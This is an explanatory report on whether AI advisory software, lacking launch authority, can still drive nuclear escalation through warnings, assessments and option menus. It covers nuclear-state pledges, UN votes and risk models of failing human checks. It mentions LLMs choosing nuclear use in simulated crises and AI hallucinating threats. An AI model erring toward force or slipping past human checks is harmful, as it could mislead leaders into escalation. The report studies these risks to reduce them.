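# Whether an AI system without launch authority can still cause nuclear escalation through its recommendations

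## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI advice enters

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In each, a leader or small group of leaders holds launch authority, the legal and technical power to order the use of those weapons. In the United States, the president holds it. No government has said that it has given this power to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and several have promised to keep it with humans. But leaders rely on other people and machines to prepare the warnings, intelligence assessments and lists of options from which they choose, and AI software can help prepare all of these. The question is whether such software, which has no power to launch weapons, can still cause nuclear escalation through its recommendations.

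Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and displays a 90 percent probability that a missile attack is under way. The program is not connected to any weapon. An officer reports the figure to the head of state, who puts missile crews on alert and sends nuclear-armed bombers into the air. The rival state sees the bombers and raises its own alert level. If the figure was wrong, a false alarm has moved two countries closer to nuclear war, even though humans gave every order.

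RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, recounts a false alarm from 5 October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, the North American air defence command, of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar's signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway. The station corrected the warning before NORAD had informed the president. The computer behind the warning was far cruder than present-day AI, but it held the same place in the decision chain and could only raise an alarm.

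### What counts as escalation

Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Firing a nuclear weapon is the extreme case, but nuclear alerts and threats count too. In the invented example, escalation has already happened by the time the bombers take off, even if they all return without launching anything. Governments have also deliberately used nuclear threats to apply pressure without firing a nuclear weapon. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the United States in the Taiwan Strait Crisis and Pakistan in the Kargil War, its 1999 conflict with India.

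A leader may also escalate inadvertently, by taking a deliberate action without expecting the other side to see it as escalatory. One plausible source of such escalation is what American planners call "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, AI increasingly contributes to the forecasts on which these operations depend. The state that disables a launcher regards this as defence, but the launcher's owner may conclude that a first strike has begun. When the first Trump administration included attack operations in its missile-defence policy, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that Russia and China would not accept the American description of the new capabilities as defensive.

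### Authority, equipment and the five functions

John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, used to direct the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates two terms that people often run together. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it: the people, procedures and equipment that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which belong to NC2 and which NC3 makes possible:

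- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and events around the world.
- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons.
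- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an operation, or to destroy or disable weapons.

The leader exercises launch authority in the decision-making function, and force direction puts the resulting order into effect. AI can work in the other three functions, and in the consultations before the decision, without holding any launch authority. Software used this way is decision support, which means it informs a human decision but does not make it. It might sort data, judge threats or rank options. Its recommendations include any output that favours a conclusion or an action, such as the assessment "attack probable" or a list of three options that omits a fourth.

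Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the distinction between NC2 and NC3 is harder to dismiss as pedantic now that advanced AI can affect both, in different ways, though he concedes that the criticism used to be fair. A faulty program in a radar station is a defect in the equipment, but a staff officer who drafts the president's options with a chatbot changes how the president exercises authority, even if no NC3 equipment contains AI.

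The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop at which 30 people from nuclear and AI policy tried to sort nuclear uses of AI by risk. Participants saw little risk in maintenance and force management, and more in planning, targeting and decision support. They put early warning among the lower-stakes uses, which looks odd after the Moon episode, but they had in mind programs that merge streams of data by fixed rules. Their concern grew when they turned to generative AI, which produces new text or images.

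Any such sorting covers only some of the relevant systems. According to the workshop, the NC3 network includes over 200 official programmes, and Shanahan counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone. Output from conventional sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools outside any nuclear programme can also reach the people who make nuclear decisions.

### One warning, from sensor to leader

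A missile warning starts when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor or a radar picks up an object in flight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that human operators then interpret the data. AI could filter the data before it reaches them. It could estimate whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, compare its infrared signature with those of known missiles, or identify readings that suggest a broken sensor. This could reduce false alarms, but the filter would remove some tracks before any officer had looked at them, so one with a blind spot could discard a real launch.

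The next step is to combine data from the sensors. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to do this for space and missile threats. Its specification, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), covers live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two, and alerts should carry a confidence score. That score is a judgement about what the data show, which goes beyond sorting them. An operator who reads "missile launch, 0.9" sees the estimate first and the data behind it later, if at all. The unit also asked for transparent reasoning and a record of the data's sources, which would let an operator check the score if there is time.

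Someone then has to interpret the launch, which could be a test, a satellite on its way to orbit, an accident or the start of a war. Agahi's main caution is that a program may be good at spotting launches and still lack the political and military context that shows whether one is a threat. Intelligence staff supply that context in written assessments. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, could summarise the underlying reports for them, but every summary leaves things out. Shanahan adds that LLM output from outside the nuclear system may shape such assessments without attribution. A president's advisers might then read an assessment without knowing that software had helped write it.

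Finally, the president receives a menu of options. Planners prepare it in advance, and AI could rank or revise the options as a conflict develops. In *Nukes and AI*, Schneider interviewed Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council under President Biden. Vaddi imagines software that advises the president that certain targets matter little for the political objective, or that other strikes have already destroyed them. He points out that people would struggle to keep track of this in real time during a general nuclear war. The president chooses an option, and NC3 then transmits the order.

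Each of these steps uses the previous one's output, so a mistake in the filter can carry through to the combined picture, the written assessment and the ranking of options. The leader may then mistake one repeated error for agreement among several sources.

### Advice in minutes, days and years

Missile warning is the most dramatic case but probably not the most common. Shanahan contrasts launch on warning, where the time to decide may shrink to minutes, with situations where leaders have days or weeks to deliberate. In the minutes after an alarm, a useful AI system estimates whether an attack is real and where it is heading. In a crisis that lasts for days, leaders want to know what the opponent intends, such as whether missile launchers that have left their base are preparing to fire or hiding from a strike. They also want to know how the opponent would interpret their response.

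In planning that takes years, advice concerns which forces to build. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a forest. If American planners doubt that one nuclear weapon would destroy it, they may need two or three. If better data and a fast conventional weapon already in the region could deal with the launcher, they need not reserve a nuclear weapon for it. An assessment of how easy such launchers are to find can therefore affect the size of an arsenal, even when there is no crisis.

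The Federation of American Scientists' workshop was more worried about AI outputs meant for rapid decisions than about outputs people can validate without time pressure. It seems right that time makes checking easier, but an error that reviewers miss can stay in a war plan for years, and the officers who inherit the plan may have no reason to look for it.

### Perimeter, which could pass on launch authority

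The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the top leadership, it automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leaders. Perimeter ran on hard-coded rules and used no machine learning.

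Like an advisory system, Perimeter left the final decision to a person, but it could change who held launch authority. A warning program only affects what the holder of that authority believes, and that person may ignore it. In 2024, the United States and China agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Their agreement addressed this kind of delegation more directly than advice.

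Even the belief that a rival has automated its launch decisions may affect how leaders respond to a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz gave over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some read that an automated system controlled the launch, others that humans did. Automation made the parliamentarians nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Because the experiment concerns automated launch, it offers little direct evidence about advisory software, but it suggests that a false belief about how much a rival has automated could alter decisions in a crisis.

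The line between advising and acting can blur below the level of nuclear launch. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its threat-warning software to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", with direct links to other machines that drive automated command and control. This is far from a launch order, but when one program's estimate goes straight into another program, people may not learn of the estimate until it has already had consequences.

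### What AI does in nuclear organisations in late 2026

In the clearest use of AI inside the American nuclear system, an older, rule-based form already merges data from several command centres for early warning of an attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Scharre and Depp (2026) mention the incorporation of AI into NC3 cybersecurity but don't say how far it has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, which seems to contradict the Federation's account from three months earlier. Much of the disagreement is probably because some experts count fixed-rule software from before the current boom as AI, while others use the term for systems that learn from data.

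AI deployment is much further along in conventional and intelligence work. Project Maven, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses AI to sift and interpret drone and satellite footage, and the US military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making, works closer to nuclear matters. The New Republic cites a 2024 trade-press report that Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an undisclosed government client. Company officials have said that their work helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If the company's account is accurate, AI advice about a nuclear alert has already played a part in a real crisis.

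Rhombus's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78 percent) were accurate. The New Republic calls this too low for nuclear purposes. The figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often the predicted events happen. For example, a program that always forecasts "no missile launch tomorrow" will be right nearly all the time but will miss every launch.

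Other projects were still in development when they became public. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes two newer missile defence partnerships, between Northrop and the AI firm Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI. Such announcements are weak evidence that a working product exists, and even weaker evidence that officers rely on it.

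Some uses have so far only been requested. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for bids on threat-warning software, due on 24 September 2026. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintaining the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, to replace a search through some 60 disconnected systems. Maintenance is force management, the kind of use that worried the Federation's workshop least.

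A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 calls for AI across all military functions, according to Machi's *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (2026). In August Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, the command in charge of American nuclear forces, listed AI integration alongside the modernisation of NC3, in remarks covered by Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Scharre and Depp nonetheless judge that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) sounds far more alarmed, but its list of uses (intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support) overlaps heavily with theirs. Both accounts are consistent with AI being adopted faster around the nuclear system than inside it. One reason is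 that much of American NC3 is too outdated to run modern AI, according to participants in the Federation's workshop.

Less is publicly known about other countries. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

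### What is secret

Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret", and the public record supports this. In its request, the Defense Innovation Unit published the speed and data volume it wants, but contractors need Top Secret clearances, and test results on classified data are unlikely to become public. The Federation of American Scientists could not establish whether the United States was considering generative AI for NC3, and knew of no agreed American guidance for assessing such proposals. Outsiders do not know the error rates of the warning software now in service, which intelligence products with AI content reach a president's nuclear advisers, or how much weight those advisers give them.

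Governments may not know all of this either. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, which suggests that officials cannot already trace its use reliably.

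## The view that human launch authority contains the risk

Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, argue for this view in their interview with Schneider. Both expect AI to spread through NC3. McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear arms control, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. In this view, the decision to use the weapons has to stay human: "Pressing the button must stay with the president."

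On this view bad advice can do only limited harm, because the president is free to reject it. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision". Even if software calculates that destroying a set of targets would force the enemy to surrender, the president still has to judge whether its people would fight on, and what would follow at home and abroad. Vaddi adds that the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Mao's China all badly wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons, and sees no evidence that AI will change this. A president who received a mistaken recommendation to launch would therefore already have strong reasons to refuse. Critics answer that the power to refuse may offer little protection if the president knows only what the software supplies.

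The second part of the case is that a warning must pass several checks before it can lead to an order. During the Cold War, individual officers sometimes rejected false alarms, but Vaddi says nuclear states have since built systems in which "no one person is really put in that position". The United States, for example, would use several independent sensors to judge whether an attack was under way, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

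The checks give less protection if their faults are linked, so their value depends partly on where the AI is placed in the warning system. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite network and a radar network each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one AI program filters the data from both, a single fault in it could set off both alarms together, and that estimate no longer holds.

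Defenders can also point out that no machine's advice is known to have led to a nuclear launch, despite serious false alarms such as the Moon episode of 1960 and the 1983 failure of Oko, a partly automated Soviet warning system that reported an American missile which did not exist. This is evidence that people can contain a faulty warning, but it is weaker than it looks. Even if false warnings had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a launch, there would still have been about an even chance of no such launch between 1960 and 2026. Nearly all of the record also concerns older machines, and it leaves out alerts and threats that fell short of a launch.

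McGuire's last argument is that removing the human would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. The downside of keeping the president in charge is "a very stressful few minutes", and the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. McGuire thinks that Russia has an automated system because its leaders don't trust their personnel to carry out an order, and that the United States doesn't have this problem.

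Both men limit the claim to the first use of nuclear weapons. After that, McGuire says, "all bets are off", and AI may make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi can imagine a president, perhaps 30 years from now, approving a general option and leaving autonomous weapons already in the region to find and strike individual targets.

### What the nine nuclear-armed states have promised

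The American pledge began in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public commitment and remembers that Pentagon officials found the idea weird. It got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, partly because those officials had more pressing concerns.

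Six states have now made an official pledge of some kind, or seven if a general's remark in an interview counts for Russia. Israel and North Korea are the two without one. Su and colleagues describe national positions up to October 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the US–Chinese and French–British wording. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports India's later statement.

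| State | Date and occasion | What it promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | To keep a human in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Su and colleagues |
| France and the United Kingdom | July 2022, joint paper with the United States for a treaty conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | UN General Assembly |
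| Pakistan | September 2024, summit on responsible military AI, with France, the UK and the US | "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decision-making | Su and colleagues |
| China | 16 November 2024, joint affirmation with the United States | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | UN General Assembly |
| India | 19 October 2026, UN disarmament debate | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | News India Times |
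| Russia | December 2024, interview with the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces | No formal pledge; replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical" | Su and colleagues |
| Israel and North Korea | None | No clear official position as of October 2025 | Su and colleagues |

Only the Russian entry is doubtful. The commander objected because his force had not yet "fully studied and worked out" AI even for some routine tasks, so the objection could lapse as the technology improves. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports a stronger finding, that all five states recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including Russia, accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop. But Saltini's project relied on literature reviews and confidential talks among experts, and an expert consensus does not commit the Russian government.

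### The decision, or the advice behind it

The US–Chinese sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who ordered a strike based on a threat assessment written entirely by software would not break the promise, because a human would have given the order.

According to Su and colleagues, only a political council may authorise nuclear use in India, while a separate executive council supplies the inputs for its decision. Indian ministers could likewise abide by India's statement even if AI had drafted everything the executive council sent them.

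The American, British and French wording is broader, since "informing" a decision naturally includes warnings, intelligence assessments and menus of options. But these governments promised only to keep humans involved in that work, which doesn't rule out using AI for it. An officer who reads an AI summary and passes it on might satisfy the promise. Much also depends on what "critical" means. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully specified which informing actions must be left to humans, and Saltini could not tell how far the five recognised nuclear powers mean the same thing by a human in the loop. Saltini also found that all five see value in AI for decision support, so they are unlikely to read their promises as a ban on it.

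### Current American law and policy

The Biden administration wrote the 2022 review, and its successor has kept at least the core of the pledge. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2026 that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons, that this position had not changed, and that nobody was considering handing the decision to AI. As Vaddi paraphrases it, the assurance covers the decision but does not repeat the review's words on "informing" it. That may only be shorthand, but it leaves open whether the administration considers itself bound by the wider wording.

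By Vaddi's account, the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy, restates the need for a human in the loop and refers to "positive human actions" in executing decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi takes this to cover not only the president's original order but also the involvement of a regional commander to whom the president had delegated some decisions. The same law promotes machine learning for decision support, such as combining sensor data with intelligence, and directs the Pentagon to ensure that AI adds no risk to strategic capabilities. Congress thus extended human control from the order to its execution, while encouraging the use of AI in the advice that comes before the order.

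The military has acted on this encouragement. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

The Pentagon asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for conventional weapons with autonomous functions. Such weapons can still affect the nuclear balance. Su and colleagues note that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. Such an attack could leave a nuclear-armed state less able to tell whether missiles are on their way, but no promise about launch authority covers it.

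### Votes at the United Nations and the 2026 treaty conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, a non-binding text proposed by Mexico and the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, including those that contain AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. In the preamble, it also addressed AI advice, expressing concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about hallucinations and misleading outputs that could lead to accidental or unintended nuclear use.

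The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine opponents included six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained. Three of the governments that voted against the resolution had promised human control over "informing" actions, much the same subject, three years earlier, in 2022.

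In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), delegates explained their votes on the resolution. Egypt regretted how much negotiation had weakened the text and complained that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Japan had abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate said that one paragraph might overstate the danger "by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents". That objection is close to the reasoning behind the human veto, which is that an AI error has to get past people before it can cause anything.

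In the same session, the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, warning against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the US vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook. That outlook can't fully explain the nuclear vote, because Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, which passed by 167 to 5. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the broader resolution led to an informal meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security. By October the United States was arguing that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

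The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it added no commitment on AI. Before it met, a group of non-nuclear states called the Stockholm Initiative had submitted a paper warning that design flaws, biased data or misuse of AI could contribute to nuclear use. On 4 December the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

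### Why defenders prefer a narrow promise

Defenders can answer the complaint about narrow wording by pointing to what rivals will accept. Vaddi would not call the 2024 US–Chinese text an agreement, but counts it as a win to get "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting". McGuire stresses how rarely China commits itself to anything on nuclear policy. The UN vote partly supports them, since none of the five recognised nuclear powers backed a broader text. But three allies, the United States, Britain and France, did agree on broader wording in 2022, at least while they left the key terms undefined.

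McGuire looked for other limits while working for the AI commission and the White House, but found none as clear as the one reserving the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. The Pentagon is reluctant to draw other red lines because automation will keep increasing and will bring large military advantages. McGuire would accept one more for the foreseeable future, a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems, but neither limit would restrict AI advice.

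A promise between two rivals to keep AI out of their threat assessments would also be hard to verify. Inspectors would need to see the software behind each side's sensors and follow intelligence reports from the analyst to the leader, which is what both militaries most want to hide. And a government could change the software after the inspectors left.

A broader promise would be hard to verify, but so is the narrow promise to keep launch decisions in human hands, because outsiders cannot inspect those decisions either. The narrow promise is credible mainly because leaders rarely want to give up their power over nuclear weapons. That reluctance has limits, since Soviet leaders accepted automatic delegation of launch authority through the Perimeter system.

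Su and colleagues quote critics who think the existing pledges provide "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to back them up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that would turn the principle into working safeguards. Officials from some non-nuclear states object to a rule requiring humans to decide because they fear it will make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their resistance kept such a clause out of a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023.

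Instead of further red lines, McGuire proposes that the United States make its systems secure and reliable and encourage other countries to adopt similar standards, since a rival's accident-prone system would endanger Americans too. Each government would then test its own AI advice, and its rivals would have to take the results largely on trust.

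## The view that advice alone can cause escalation

People who hold this view accept that a human leader will give any order to use nuclear weapons, but they worry about what that leader will believe at the time. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in September 2026 that questions of human control are "insufficient". It is unclear what meaningful control would be when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move too fast for them to do anything else.

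The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, stated this view early and clearly. In 2017 it held three workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) judged that the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of launchers or command systems. They added that AI could have an influence without such control, because simulations and data analysis already informed human decisions. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), they warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely "even if it never exerts direct control over nuclear weapons".

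That warning went beyond advice to include the fear that AI would help states find their rivals' hidden missiles and submarines. Some people at the RAND workshops were already uneasy about mixing AI with nuclear decisions because they had experience of earlier attempts to write algorithms for related tasks, which had produced poor results.

### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI output reaches the people who make nuclear decisions.
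2. Some of that output errs toward force, for instance by overstating a threat or ranking a strike too high.
3. People sometimes adopt the error.
4. The checks that come afterwards sometimes fail to catch it.

If all of this happens in one crisis, a state may escalate when it would otherwise have held back. It must all happen in the same crisis, because each premise could be true on its own while the conclusion was false. For example, officials might adopt only trivial errors, while later checks caught every serious one.

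Few dispute that AI output reaches decision-makers, or soon will. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of over 60 people from government, industry and research, who warned that AI in decision support could present "extreme risks". AI assessments of conventional threats can also affect nuclear decisions, because some military systems serve both purposes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles of either kind.

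LLMs do err toward force, at least in simulated crises, where they have often chosen to use nuclear weapons. It is less clear how often people would accept such errors. SIPRI thinks that an opaque recommendation can bias a leader toward acting, though it also calls AI's influence on nuclear escalation relatively underexplored. Chaudhry and Klein (2023) make a stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They assert that people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's claim that an enemy had launched a nuclear weapon, whether or not it was right. Their source is a BBC News article about trust in machines. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected such a claim in 1983, so it seems safer to say that people would sometimes accept one than that they usually would.

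### Causing a decision and making it

Under the usual counterfactual test, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. For example, a prime minister might put nuclear submarines on alert after reading an AI summary with the false claim that a rival has moved its warheads out of storage. The error caused the alert unless the prime minister would still have ordered it after reading an accurate summary, with everything else the same.

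In both cases the prime minister made the decision. A surgeon who operates because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples has also made a decision, but the laboratory's mistake caused it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* says that a human in the loop has traditionally meant someone who checks what the warning systems report and makes the "final decisions". Bad advice can cause escalation even when a human still does both.

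The escalation may even be intentional. SIPRI gives the example of a state that sees a pre-emptive strike as its best option because its assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent, and classes this as deliberate rather than inadvertent escalation. If software produced a false assessment of this kind, the leader would have meant to strike but would not have done so without the error.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) challenges this view on political grounds. It argues that leaders are too confident in themselves ever to blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may well be true, but the advice may have formed that judgement. Su and colleagues worry that operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own independent judgement. The commentary also accepts that AI can make war more likely by adding to misperception,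 so it disagrees with this view less than its title suggests.

To apply the counterfactual test, we have to choose what would replace the AI's advice. If the replacement is a perfect summary, any error that changes the outcome is a cause. But a government deciding whether to adopt the software should compare it with the summary its human staff would have written. If the staff would have made the same mistake, the AI made no difference to the outcome.

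### The risk as a product of probabilities

For a single crisis, let R mean that AI output reaches the decision-makers, E that it errs toward force, A that they adopt the error, and F that the later checks fail and the state escalates. Let N mean that the state would not have escalated if its leaders had relied on human staff instead. The probability that AI advice causes an escalation is then:

P(R) × P(E | R) × P(A | R, E) × P(F | R, E, A) × P(N | R, E, A, F)

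The upright bar means "given", so P(E | R) is the probability of an error toward force given that AI output reaches the decision-makers. With invented values of 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.75, the product is 0.003, or three escalations per 1,000 crises. Over 100 such crises, the chance of at least one escalation would be about 26 percent.

A strong check at any point lowers the total risk. If the later checks failed once in 100 times instead of once in 10, the risk would fall to a tenth. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, fears that flaws in AI could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Rautenbach proposes that governments strengthen one of these checks by taking silo-based missiles off high alert or giving up launch-on-warning strategies, which would give leaders more time to examine the AI's output. Rautenbach doesn't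 oppose AI in NC3 as such, and blames rushed integration for most of the danger.

A good average record does not show that a check is safe. Suppose the later checks fail 10 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time when the reviewers have read the same AI summary as everyone else. The risk in those cases is 0.024, eight times the earlier figure. Checks could fail in a similar way without any shared software, because officials adopt errors that seem plausible, and a reviewer may find them plausible for the same reasons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a related concern about official safety reviews of nuclear systems, which have tended to assume that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test them adequately. AI may undermine both assumptions.

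The product is above zero unless one of its factors is exactly zero, which hardly anyone would claim. So it is hard to deny that advice can cause escalation, but that alone is of little use to a government. Vaddi and McGuire could accept it and still believe that the president's veto and the other checks make the product tiny. The product also leaves out any escalation that AI advice prevents, which one would have to subtract to find the overall effect.

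In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want governments to estimate the probability that an AI failure leads to nuclear escalation. They propose using event trees, which engineers use to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In their example, an AI system hallucinates a threat. Backup systems may correct the data automatically, or human operators may check the source data from the early-warning system. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for strike recommendations. Analysts would calculate the probability that every safeguard fails, then do the same for all the other possible starting failures.

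Saltini and Pan suggest, as one possible target, keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. This is very demanding. If AI produced one false threat a year, three independent safeguards that each failed once in 200 times would fall just short, because all three would fail at once in 1 of every 8 million cases. They admit that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failings, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Their tree also ends in nuclear war, and there are probably fewer safeguards against a lesser step such as a bomber alert, which a leader can order on weaker evidence and expects to be able to reverse.

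In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi recommends a popular safeguard in which states keep early-warning systems disconnected from launch commands and use AI only as a decision-support tool. These measures would stop a warning program from directly triggering a launch, but they don't affect the product calculated above, because that calculation already assumes that the AI only advises.

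### How advice can go wrong

The best evidence concerns unintentional error. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recalls that the Soviet system in 1983 mistook sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though humans were in the loop. Neither system resembled a modern LLM, but both presented something harmless as an attack. Machine-learning systems can also be brittle, meaning that small changes in their input ruin their performance. Rautenbach describes a program that consistently beat Atari video games until graduate students added one or two random pixels to the screen. That example is old and today's models are far more capable, but they can still produce confident falsehoods, the failure at the start of Saltini and Pan's event tree.

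Biased data can distort advice even when the program works as designed. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants that favoured men because it was trained on the résumés of past successful candidates, who were mostly men. Rautenbach argues that a warning system could pick up its trainers' assumptions about an enemy in the same way, and give routine military activity so much weight that it reports a coming attack. The analogy with the well-documented bias in hiring is reasonable, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot examine the training data of a real warning system.

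Sometimes an AI system has correct data but lacks context. According to War on the Rocks, Petrov suspected a malfunction because the reported number of missiles was oddly low and ground radars had not picked them up. A program that only classifies satellite readings could not have reasoned this way. A present-day LLM probably could, since it has learned from a great deal of writing on nuclear strategy. It would be more likely to miss something nobody had written down, such as a private assurance from one leader to another.

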